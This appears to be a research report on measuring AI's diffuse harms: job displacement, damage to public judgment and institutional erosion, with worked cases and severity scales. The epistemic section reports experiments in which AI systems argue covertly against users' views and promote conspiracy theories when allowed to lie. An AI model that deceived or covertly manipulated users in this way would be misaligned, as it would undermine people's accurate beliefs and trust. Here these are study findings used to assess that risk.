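In Cox's example, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, which makes a grid of four cells. The two values always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 has high severity but low frequency, so it gets a medium rating, although its risk is only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both and gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14, four times as large.

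The matrix that Wisakanto and colleagues use also wrongly ranks some risks above others with more expected deaths. It assigns level 7 to a 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths), but level 6 to a 1 in 20,000 chance of 100 million deaths (5,000 expected deaths).

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a risk matrix on Canadian data for 12 hazards from blood transfusions, in which the more severe infections were rarer. The matrix separated low risks from medium ones correctly, although hazards within the "low" category differed by a factor of 1,000. It put risks in the wrong order only after the researchers added invented hazards to fill a gap in the data. They concluded that people should use matrices to inform decisions but not to make them.

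That reassurance may not extend to comparing diffuse harm with catastrophe. Diffuse harms are often nearly certain and moderate in any one year, while the catastrophes that safety policies cover are unlikely and extreme. A matrix is least reliable in this situation, where the more likely harms are less severe. A scale for societal harm would also need to add up low risks and compare levels across different kinds of consequences. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues cite, no number of low risks adds up to a medium one, and such comparisons are difficult.

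### Counting one loss twice

At $50,000 per worker, the lost pay in Case B is equivalent to 5,000 deaths, while the row for jobs equates the same layoffs to about 3,300. Adding the two rows would give more than 8,000 deaths, but it would mostly count the same loss twice, because lost income is a large part of why unemployment is harmful. People who lose their jobs also lose status, routine and company.

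The AI Incident Tracker has a mild form of this problem, since one incident can cause several types of harm. MIT warns that the tracker's counts overlap across categories, so readers can't add them up to get the total number of incidents.

One remedy is to score each harm only by its highest level in any row, as the Delphi panel did. This prevents double counting but ignores breadth, because a harm at level 3 in five rows gets the same score as one at level 3 in a single row. Another is to define the rows so that they don't overlap, for example by limiting the jobs row to effects of unemployment other than lost pay. This is more accurate but requires more data.

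### One total or several scores

A scale can avoid many of these difficulties by reporting a separate score for each kind of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends graded scales for harms such as loss of life, property damage and economic disruption. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single figure for an AI system "loses critical information". They sort risks into six groups, which include governance breakdown and the erosion of the social fabric. Their report card still shows the highest risk level found, presumably because busy readers want a single figure.

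A profile is enough to rank two harms when one is worse in every respect. It can't rank cases A and B, because the attack causes more deaths and property damage while the layoffs eliminate more jobs. Separate limits for each kind of harm still imply exchange rates. If a company must act at either 700 deaths or 200,000 lost jobs, whoever set those limits has decided that the two deserve the same response.

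Publishing the profile with the rates at which each ranking would change is probably better than choosing between the two formats. Readers could then see that the layoffs outrank the attack unless one death is worse than about 3,850 lost years of work. For Case D, they would only need to decide whether a country's loss of independent courts and a free press is worse than 260 deaths, which is what the attack is equivalent to if each death is valued at $10 million. Many people could answer that even if they couldn't put a price on either.

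## Measuring labor displacement

Case B, in which automation puts a million workers out of a job for a year each, is the easiest of the diffuse test cases to measure. Economists have used decades of tax and payroll records to track people who lost their jobs, so there are good estimates of the lost pay and rougher ones of the lost years of life. Estimating how many jobs AI has eliminated so far is much harder.

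### Displacement and its neighbors

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts workers as displaced if they lose their main job because of their employer's operating decisions, according to Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) in *Job Displacement and Mortality*. A worker whose company closes a call center is displaced, but one who resigns is not. Four other things often get mixed up with displacement:

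- **Exposure** describes how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) are an official classification of this kind. A translator can be highly exposed and busier than ever.
- **Slower hiring** displaces nobody. Its victims are people who never got a job, and they may not know that it would have existed.
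- **Falling wages** can hurt workers who keep their jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimate that AI costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year in pay, or about $4,800 each, with no detectable effect on employment.
- **Ordinary turnover** is enormous. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, by the estimate of Davis and von Wachter (2011) in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, and many of those people lost little. At that rate, Case B's million layoffs would be less than 1% of all layoffs over four years.

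A score limited to displacement would give the $28 billion pay cut a zero, so slower hiring and lower pay need their own entries.

Displacement itself can be counted in several ways, and each leaves something out.

| Count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| People displaced | A week between jobs counts the same as ten years without one |
| Months without work | Ignores lower pay in the next job |
| Lifetime earnings lost | A lawyer's job counts for more than a cleaner's |
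| Deaths | Few studies, mostly of older or long-serving men |
| Life satisfaction | Depends on surveys and on how long the loss lasts |

### Pay after a mass layoff

Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare the pay of men who left shrinking companies with that of similar men who kept their jobs. The men who left were 50 or younger, had spent at least three years at a company with 50 or more employees, and left while it was making lasting cuts of at least 30% of its workforce.

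In the first year, displaced men's earnings fell, relative to the comparison group, by 25% of their former pay if the layoff came during an economic expansion and by 39% if it came during a recession. Most found other work, but at lower wages or for fewer hours. Ten to 20 years later, men laid off in an expansion were still about 10% behind, and those laid off in a recession were 15–20% behind.

Over 20 years, the average loss from a layoff was 1.71 years of former pay, with future losses discounted at 5% a year. The loss was 1.06 years when national unemployment was below 5%, and 2.82 years when it was 8% or higher. Women lost 1.5 years on average. A simple count of displaced people would miss that the same layoff can be nearly three times as costly in a bad job market.

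These estimates depend on the comparison group. Davis and von Wachter's comparison group left out people who quit or who lost their jobs at companies without a mass layoff. Including these people reduces the estimated losses by about a quarter, because some of them lost pay too.

### Deaths after a layoff

Sullivan and von Wachter matched the pay records of Pennsylvania men with death records up to 2006. Each man had worked for a single employer from 1974 to 1979, and those counted as displaced left their jobs between 1980 and 1986 as their companies shrank by 30% or more. Their death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after the layoff, and still 10–15% higher 20 years later. If that difference lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Men displaced near retirement age lost little, perhaps because they had pensions and public health insurance.

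Companies might lay off their least healthy workers first, which would make job loss look deadlier than it is. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking companies, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable companies. After adjusting for the share of workers displaced, they found long-run effects of about the same size.

The result may not apply elsewhere. Pennsylvania had an unusually deep recession, and Davis and von Wachter call its mortality figures "a very bad case scenario". European studies found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway but not in Finland. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of older men, found that losing a job when a company closed raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points.

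National death rates often fall in recessions, perhaps because people have more time to look after their health and have fewer accidents. Sullivan and von Wachter see no conflict between this and higher death rates among displaced workers, because the average worker in a recession doesn't suffer the lasting pay cut that a displaced worker does. But researchers have to follow individuals, because the national death rate alone could make layoffs look beneficial.

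### Life satisfaction without work

Unemployment is correlated with depression, low self-esteem and unhappiness. The correlation doesn't show how much of the unhappiness is caused by losing a job, since depressed people may be more likely to lose one.

The British Treasury's example value for becoming unemployed is £5,980 a year. At £13,000 per WELLBY, that is a loss of 0.46 points of life satisfaction, or a fall from 7.5 to about 7 on the 10-point scale. People don't seem to adapt to unemployment, so the loss should continue for as long as they are out of work, and it may continue afterwards if the next job is worse.

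### Case B in money, DALYs and WELLBYs

Suppose the million workers earn $50,000 a year on average. The low, middle and high estimates in money are as follows:

1. The low estimate counts only the missing year of pay, which is $50 billion.
2. The middle estimate starts from the loss in an expansion, 1.59 years of pay, of which about 0.25 falls in the first year. Workers in Case B lose the whole first year, so the loss is 1.59 − 0.25 + 1 = 2.34 years, or $117 billion.
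3. The high estimate does the same for a recession. The loss is 2.50 − 0.39 + 1 = 3.11 years, or $156 billion.

For DALYs, only the deaths have usable estimates:

1. The low estimate is zero, in line with the Finnish result.
2. The middle estimate applies the Dutch figure to all million workers, which gives 6,000 extra deaths in five years. If each person lost 20 years of life, the total is 120,000 DALYs. The Pennsylvania data give a similar number of deaths. In the years soon after the layoffs, 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 of the others, which would mean about 7,400 extra deaths per million workers over five years.
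3. The high estimate is 1.5 years of life for every worker, or 1.5 million DALYs.

The low estimate is 460,000 WELLBYs, from a 0.46-point drop in life satisfaction lasting one year. The middle estimate adds 120,000 lost years of life at seven WELLBYs each, for a total of 1.3 million. The high estimate instead adds 1.5 million lost years and assumes that half of the drop in satisfaction lasts another five years, for a total of about 12.1 million.

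| Unit | Case A | Case B, low | Case B, middle | Case B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $2.6 billion, with deaths at $10 million each | $50 billion | $117 billion | $156 billion |
| DALYs | 2,400 | 0 | 120,000 | 1.5 million |
| WELLBYs | 16,800 | 460,000 | 1.3 million | 12.1 million |

The layoffs come out worse than the cyberattack in every cell except one. If job loss kills nobody, the attack is worse in DALYs, at least before counting the depression that unemployment causes. But very little mortality would make the layoffs worse, since 2,400 lost years spread over a million workers is about 21 hours each.

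The middle estimate also casts doubt on the six-level scale's rate of 300 lost jobs per death, which makes Case B equivalent to about 3,300 deaths. If the Dutch figure held for all million workers, the layoffs would kill 6,000 people, not counting the harm from lost pay or unhappiness. But the Dutch figure comes from older men and would probably be too high for a workforce that included many people in their twenties.

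Adding the rows together would count some harm twice. Sullivan and von Wachter discuss this problem for earnings and deaths. The lost pay already includes the harm of earlier death if displaced workers die sooner because they choose to spend less on their health, but not if they die sooner from a loss of status. Sullivan and von Wachter think the truth is closer to the second case, which would justify adding most of the value of the lost years to the lost pay.

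The estimates also leave out the effects on workers' families. *The Human Downsides of Job Loss in Good Times and Bad* describes a Canadian study in which children earned 9% less as young adults if their fathers had lost a job when the children were 11 to 14. But the estimates overcount AI's harm in one way, because some of the million workers would have lost their jobs anyway. If 2% of workers are displaced in an ordinary year, about 8% of the million would be displaced over four years without AI, and a score for AI should subtract those losses.

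### Evidence on AI and jobs so far

The clearest sign of an effect is in the hiring of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other occupations, after adjusting for company-wide changes. In the August 2026 revision, with data through June, the gap is 19%. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the revision reports no evidence of economy-wide displacement.

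French data look similar. In October 2026, *Generative AI* by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. It also reported that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and the rest.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that among the new college graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

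Other researchers find little or no displacement. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

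Workers report more displacement than payroll data suggest. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which would be nearly five million people if the same share held for all American workers. But that estimate rests on about 40 answers, and employees rarely know why an employer cut their job. Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

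Official employment totals can't settle the matter, because Case B could happen in full without being visible in them. Its million layoffs over four years would average about 21,000 a month. In 2026, the monthly change in US payrolls ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The typical revision between the first and third estimates for a month was 53,000 in 2025 (Econbrowser, *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators*, 2026).

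A different weakness of the unemployment rate is that it doesn't count people who have given up looking for work as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because people had left the labor force, which shrank by a million over the year.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study measures and what it uses as a baseline.

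| Source | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026 revision | Young workers in less-exposed occupations | Number employed |
| Fairlie and Wu | The previous four years, older graduates, and young people without degrees | Unemployment |
| Edlich and Slok | Occupations that use AI less, before and after 2023 | Wages and employment |
| Dixon's survey | Each worker's own opinion | Jobs lost to AI |

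The relative employment gap between exposed and less-exposed occupations does not show how many jobs were lost. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers. If the exposed group falls to 89 while the other grows to 110, the gap is 19%. The gap is also 19% if the exposed group stays at 100 and the other grows to 123, even though no jobs have disappeared. A severity score needs to distinguish between these two cases.

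The payroll and household results can also both be right. A graduate who would have become a programmer but takes a job in a shop adds to the payroll gap, lowers average earnings and leaves the unemployment rate unchanged. The Census Bureau's finding about lower-paying sectors fits this explanation. If the explanation is correct, the main harm so far is worse first jobs, and a score based on unemployment would not count that harm.

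Fairlie and Wu point out that the pandemic makes it hard to choose a baseline year, since the job market was first severely depressed and then unusually strong. A study that starts at the peak of the recovery may attribute to AI a decline that would have happened anyway.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. That is reasonable, because the gap they found shrinks when they account for education, began partly before generative AI, and is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. However, the gap has kept widening since they first reported it, and it persists when they exclude technology companies.

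### Moving up a severity level

The six-level scale rates job losses at level 3 once 200,000 people have been out of work for a year or more, and at level 4 once 12 million have. These thresholds don't work well for a single country. Portugal's labor force is less than half of 12 million, so job losses there could never reach level 4. A national scale should instead use the share of workers who lose their jobs. In Case B, that would be about 0.6% of workers in the United States but nearly a fifth in Portugal.

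Whatever the thresholds, moving a country up a level should require four observations:

- The number of people out of work for a year or more passes the next threshold, including those who want a job but have stopped looking.
- The increase is larger than a forecast without AI would predict, by more than the usual error in such forecasts.
- It is concentrated in occupations where AI replaces workers, not where it assists them.
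- Records that follow individuals show that they lost jobs or failed to find any, and did not simply change occupation.

American data could probably reveal a move from level 3 to level 4, because twelve million people is about 7% of the labor force, more than the whole unemployment rate in November 2026. Level 3 would be harder to detect, since 200,000 people is only about 0.1%. No study has shown that AI has put that many Americans out of work for a year, but the possibility can't be ruled out from national statistics. Detecting it would take linked records like those Davis and von Wachter used, which arrive years late. Until they are available, the score should be given as a range of levels.

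### New jobs and lower prices

In Dixon's survey, about 6% of workers said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, twice as many as said they had lost one to it. This net gain does not rule out harm, because the people who gained jobs may not be those who lost them, and the new jobs may pay more or less than the old ones.

When a displaced worker takes one of the new jobs, that worker's months without work and lost earnings already reflect the benefit. Subtracting the new job as well would count it twice. New jobs that go to other people belong in a separate entry for gains.

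Lower prices belong there too, measured against what prices would have been without AI. American prices rose 3.7% in the year to November 2026, faster than hourly wages, so any saving from AI has only made the increase smaller.

Such savings could easily exceed the total losses. If AI saved each of 340 million Americans $350, the gain would be $119 billion, slightly more than the middle estimate for Case B. But the million displaced workers would each have lost $117,000, and $350 would do little for them. The gain and the loss are nearly equal in dollars but probably would not be in WELLBYs, because a small saving hardly changes how satisfied people are with their lives.

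The severity level should therefore depend on displaced workers' losses, after counting any new work and compensation they actually received. The gains to everyone else matter instead when deciding whether to slow the automation or let it continue and use part of the $119 billion to pay those workers.

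## Measuring damage to public knowledge and judgment

Epistemic degradation is a loss in a population's ability to form accurate beliefs and correct its errors. In Case C, for example, the share of adults who can tell true news from false falls by ten percentage points in five years. Researchers have to test how well people judge what they read, because no existing records track it the way payroll records track job losses.

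*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could damage public knowledge and judgment. AI could persuade or manipulate people, it could lead them to rely on it to think for them, and feedback between people and AI systems could narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Each of these can do more than one kind of damage, and each kind of damage needs its own measure.

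### Four kinds of loss

| Loss | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More false beliefs | Knowledge surveys | Results depend on which facts the survey covers |
| Less skill at judging claims | News-discernment tests; calibration tests | Test items go out of date; a person can be well calibrated and ignorant |
| Less justified trust in good sources | Trust surveys | Somebody has to decide which sources are good |
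| Less variety of views | Similarity of people's writing or opinions | People also become more alike when they all learn the truth |

In a news-discernment test, people read a mixture of real and invented stories and judge which are real. The usual score is the share of real stories they believe minus the share of invented stories they believe. Someone who believes 80% of the real stories and 40% of the invented ones scores 40 points. If that person turns cynical and believes only 50% and 10%, the score is still 40, although they now reject half of the real stories. Researchers should therefore report both shares.

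The choice of stories also affects what the scores measure. If researchers reuse the same fakes every year, they measure people's skill at spotting them, but if they collect new ones, scores can also fall because the forgeries got better. Case C could reflect either a decline in skill or better forgeries. People are fooled equally often in both situations, but lessons in spotting fakes would help more if skill had declined.

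Calibration tests compare how sure people are with how often they are right. If they are 80% sure on average but right 65% of the time, they are overconfident by 15 points. Overconfident people see less reason to check a claim. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which people scored higher on logic problems with ChatGPT's help but overestimated how well they had done. Calibration tests need to be paired with a measure of accuracy, because someone who guesses at random and knows they are guessing can be perfectly calibrated.

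Trust is the easiest of the four to misread. The gap between people's trust in good and bad sources is a better measure than their average trust. Suppose people rate their trust in an accurate newspaper at 60 out of 100 and their trust in a website that invents stories at 50. A few years later the ratings are 58 and 20. Average trust has dropped from 55 to 39, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 38, and people have become much better at telling the two sources apart. Falling trust in newspapers would also be a sign of good judgment in a country like Case D, where the press loses its independence.

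For variety, a simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen people hold different views:

variety = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of people who hold view i. If three views have 50%, 30% and 20% support, the chance is 62%. If the shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, it falls to 34%. For writing, researchers can have software convert each text into a list of numbers and calculate how close the lists are. An experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that generative AI made individuals more creative but made their work more alike as a group. That could be bad for literature without making anyone less accurate about the world.

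### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

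| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. In the fourth experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers from a fundraising firm. People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the comparison group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

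The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Shifts in policy opinion don't measure epistemic damage, because changing one's mind about a policy is not an error. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. More worryingly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could hardly inspect the reasons they were given. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive.

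When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use than a paid 14-minute argument about policy. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

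The covert chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

Covert arguments may be stronger than the small effect suggests, because users who seldom mention a policy give the chatbot few chances to argue about it. This hardly matters for a severity score, since real users may not mention the policy much either. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people's political use of AI is mostly practical, with looking up information, writing and dealing with documents making up 89.5% of their political messages. The small effect is less reassuring about campaigns that initiate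 contact with voters, or about subjects that come up every day, such as health.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies has carried over to the real world. This fits the field experiment, but it would also fit effects that are real but small. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not detect a one-point shift.

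### AI as a source of accurate beliefs

The same ability can correct mistakes. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system, and their belief in it fell by about 12 points even when the AI was not told to persuade them and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. The effect was clearly weaker when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence.

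In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When allowed to lie, the AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative. Later corrections reversed the damage. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to try. Whether these conversations harm public knowledge therefore depends heavily on what companies let their models do.

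So far, people who look things up with a chatbot have learned about as much as people who use a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues using one or the other. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by about the same amount in both groups. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, this held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, got a similar result in the United States with questions about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but their gains were not substantively different from those of Google users.

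The score for these results depends on the baseline. Chatbots are a clear benefit compared with no information, but compared with the search engines they are replacing, they make almost no difference to what people believe after one session.

### Skill after the AI is gone

People can hold more accurate beliefs while losing the ability to reach them alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing the skill in Case C. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that steered them toward the right answer, and straight afterwards judged new headlines alone. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during the discussions. But accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because people got worse at spotting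 fakes.

That figure probably overstates the loss of skill. People took this test at the end of a session, when they may have been tired or still relying on the AI. At the start of each session, before any help, accuracy fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The study also had no group that went without AI, so boredom with the task could explain some of either decline.

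In three randomized experiments by Liu and colleagues, people solved problems with or without an AI assistant for about ten minutes, and then all worked alone.

| Task | Correct after using AI | Correct without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large, because the rules for excluding weak participants removed more of them from the group without AI. When the second experiment fixed that problem, the gap shrank to six points. Of the skills tested, reading comprehension is the most relevant to news. People who had used AI for it also skipped 8% of the test questions, compared with 1% in the other group, which suggests that some of them stopped trying rather than lost an ability. The tests came immediately after participants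 lost access to the AI, so they don't measure whether the effect lasts until the next day.

How people use the AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In the second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers went on to get 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. People chose their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, likewise found that later performance depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked for help.

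Designing a chatbot that teaches is harder than it sounds, partly because people who don't do the exercises learn little from them. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a fact-checking assistant that guides people through five steps, starting with checking whether a picture matches its caption. When the assistant asked one American to describe an image, the person replied, "I believe that was a good topic," instead of describing it.

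Evidence about long-term loss of skill is thinner. In the best-known example, experienced doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this study along with the classroom and laboratory studies and concludes that they don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

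### From one person to a population

The 12.9-point effect is a shift on a 100-point scale of agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. This is one reason that multiplying it by 50 million adults wouldn't measure the total harm.

The second would be to assume that everyone has the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps in persuasion: people have to receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers deliver the message themselves. A rough estimate for a population needs at least

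average shift = share of people reached × (lasting effect of AI − lasting effect of what it replaced)

Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible UK voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote. On the generous assumption that each of them had one conversation as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, all arguing for the same side, the average shift across all voters would be 1.7 points (0.13 × 12.9) on the day of the conversation and about 0.25 points (0.13 × 1.9) ten months later. If the AI had replaced human persuaders, the lasting difference would be 0.2 points (0.13 × 1.5). If the two sides reached equal numbers of people with equally good systems, the average shift would be close to zero.

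AI persuasion could realistically replace campaign advertisements, since campaigns already spend heavily on them. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. If a campaign switches from advertisements to AI, the net effect is the difference between the two, which is smaller than the effect of AI alone.

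Multiplying the effect per person by the number of users can also give too low a figure. One changed belief may alter others. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) separates "local" effects, which stay with a single belief, from "network-level" effects on the beliefs around it. There is slight evidence that network-level effects can be beneficial. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people whom an AI had talked out of conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump were less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second. People also repeat their beliefs to friends who never used the chatbot and so aren't counted among its users.

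Skill losses are also hard to project over time. If accuracy kept falling by 6.8 points every four weeks, even someone who started with a perfect score would be guessing at random within eight months. Hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for longer than that and can still make sense of the news. The loss must therefore slow down, reverse between sessions, or have been partly an artifact of the study.

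None of these experiments shows that Case C is happening. To find out, researchers would have to give the same test to a new random sample every year. If they tested 2,000 people each time and scored each person as pass or fail, the margin of error on the change in the pass rate would be about three percentage points. They could easily detect the full ten-point fall but not the two-point fall between one year and the next.

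### Case C on the six-level scale

Scoring Case C requires estimating what happens to the people who can no longer tell true news from false. The six-level scale by Wisakanto and colleagues, which equates one death with $10 million of damage, allows a rough calculation for a country with 50 million adults.

1. A ten-point fall affects five million people. If it builds up steadily over five years, the average number affected is 2.5 million, which makes 12.5 million person-years of weaker judgment.
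2. Suppose that in each of those years, one affected person in 100 loses an extra $2,000 to a scam, and one in 100,000 dies after refusing a vaccine or choosing a useless treatment. The average harm is $20 + $100, or $120 per affected person per year.
3. The total is $1.5 billion, equivalent to 150 deaths. That is level 2, the same level as the cyberattack in Case A, which is equivalent to 260.

The rates in the second step are guesses. It helps to know how wrong they could be before the level changed.

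| Level | Average harm per affected person per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 to $16 |
| 2 | $16 to $560 |
| 3 | $560 to $32,000 |
| 4 | Above $32,000, if level 4 begins at $400 billion |

Case C would reach level 3 only if the true figure were nearly five times the guess of $120. Effects on individuals don't seem able to reach level 4, because the average affected person would have to lose the equivalent of a year's pay every year. The experts who gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe must have been thinking of something much worse.

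Level 2 is therefore a reasonable provisional score. The baseline is unlikely to change it. If people's judgment would have declined by four points without AI, the part due to AI would be equivalent to 90 deaths, still level 2. Other assumptions matter more:

- **Help from AI.** People who can't judge a story alone may do perfectly well if they always have an accurate assistant. The harm could then be close to zero, or there could be a net gain. But if the assistant were wrong or somebody had tampered with it, millions of people could make the same mistake at once.
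- **Duration.** If people's judgment never recovered, the harm would continue at $600 million a year. It would overtake the cyberattack within two more years and reach level 3 after about nine.
- **Emergencies.** Suppose there is a 5% chance of an epidemic during the five years, and that 20,000 extra people would die in it because they believed false reports. That adds 1,000 expected deaths and moves Case C to level 3, provided that officials haven't already counted those deaths in the epidemic's own score.
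- **Elections.** The $120 covers only what happens to the people who are fooled. Five million voters who are worse at recognizing true reports could change who governs everyone else. If avoiding that risk were worth $110 to each of the country's adults, Case C would reach level 3 on this ground alone, and no experiment on chatbots can say whether $110 is too much or far too little.

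## Measuring the erosion of institutions

Institutional erosion is a lasting loss in the ability of courts, legislatures, government agencies and the press to do their work, or in the public's ability to hold them to account. In Case D, for example, a country's courts and press lose their independence over eight years. Political scientists have spent decades turning expert judgments about such institutions into numbers.

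Neither an unpopular policy nor low approval is institutional erosion. A parliament that passes a tax most voters hate is still working as long as voters can remove it. Similarly, a court may have low approval because it ruled against the majority, which is sometimes its job.

Lawful reform is harder to tell apart from erosion, because governments often weaken institutions by legal means. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues contrast two presidents in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. Rafael Correa of Ecuador abolished term limits so that he could seek a third term, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey adopted term limits as part of centralizing his authority. A list of legal changes would therefore be misleading without some judgment about their effects.

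### How V-Dem turns answers into an index

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a research project based in Sweden that rates 179 countries every year. It works roughly like this:

1. For each country, usually five or more experts answer narrow questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Each possible answer has a written definition.
2. A statistical model adjusts for experts who are stricter or more lenient than their colleagues, and gives less weight to those whose answers tend to move in the opposite direction from everyone else's.
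3. The model gives each answer a range of uncertainty, which is generally wider when the experts disagree.
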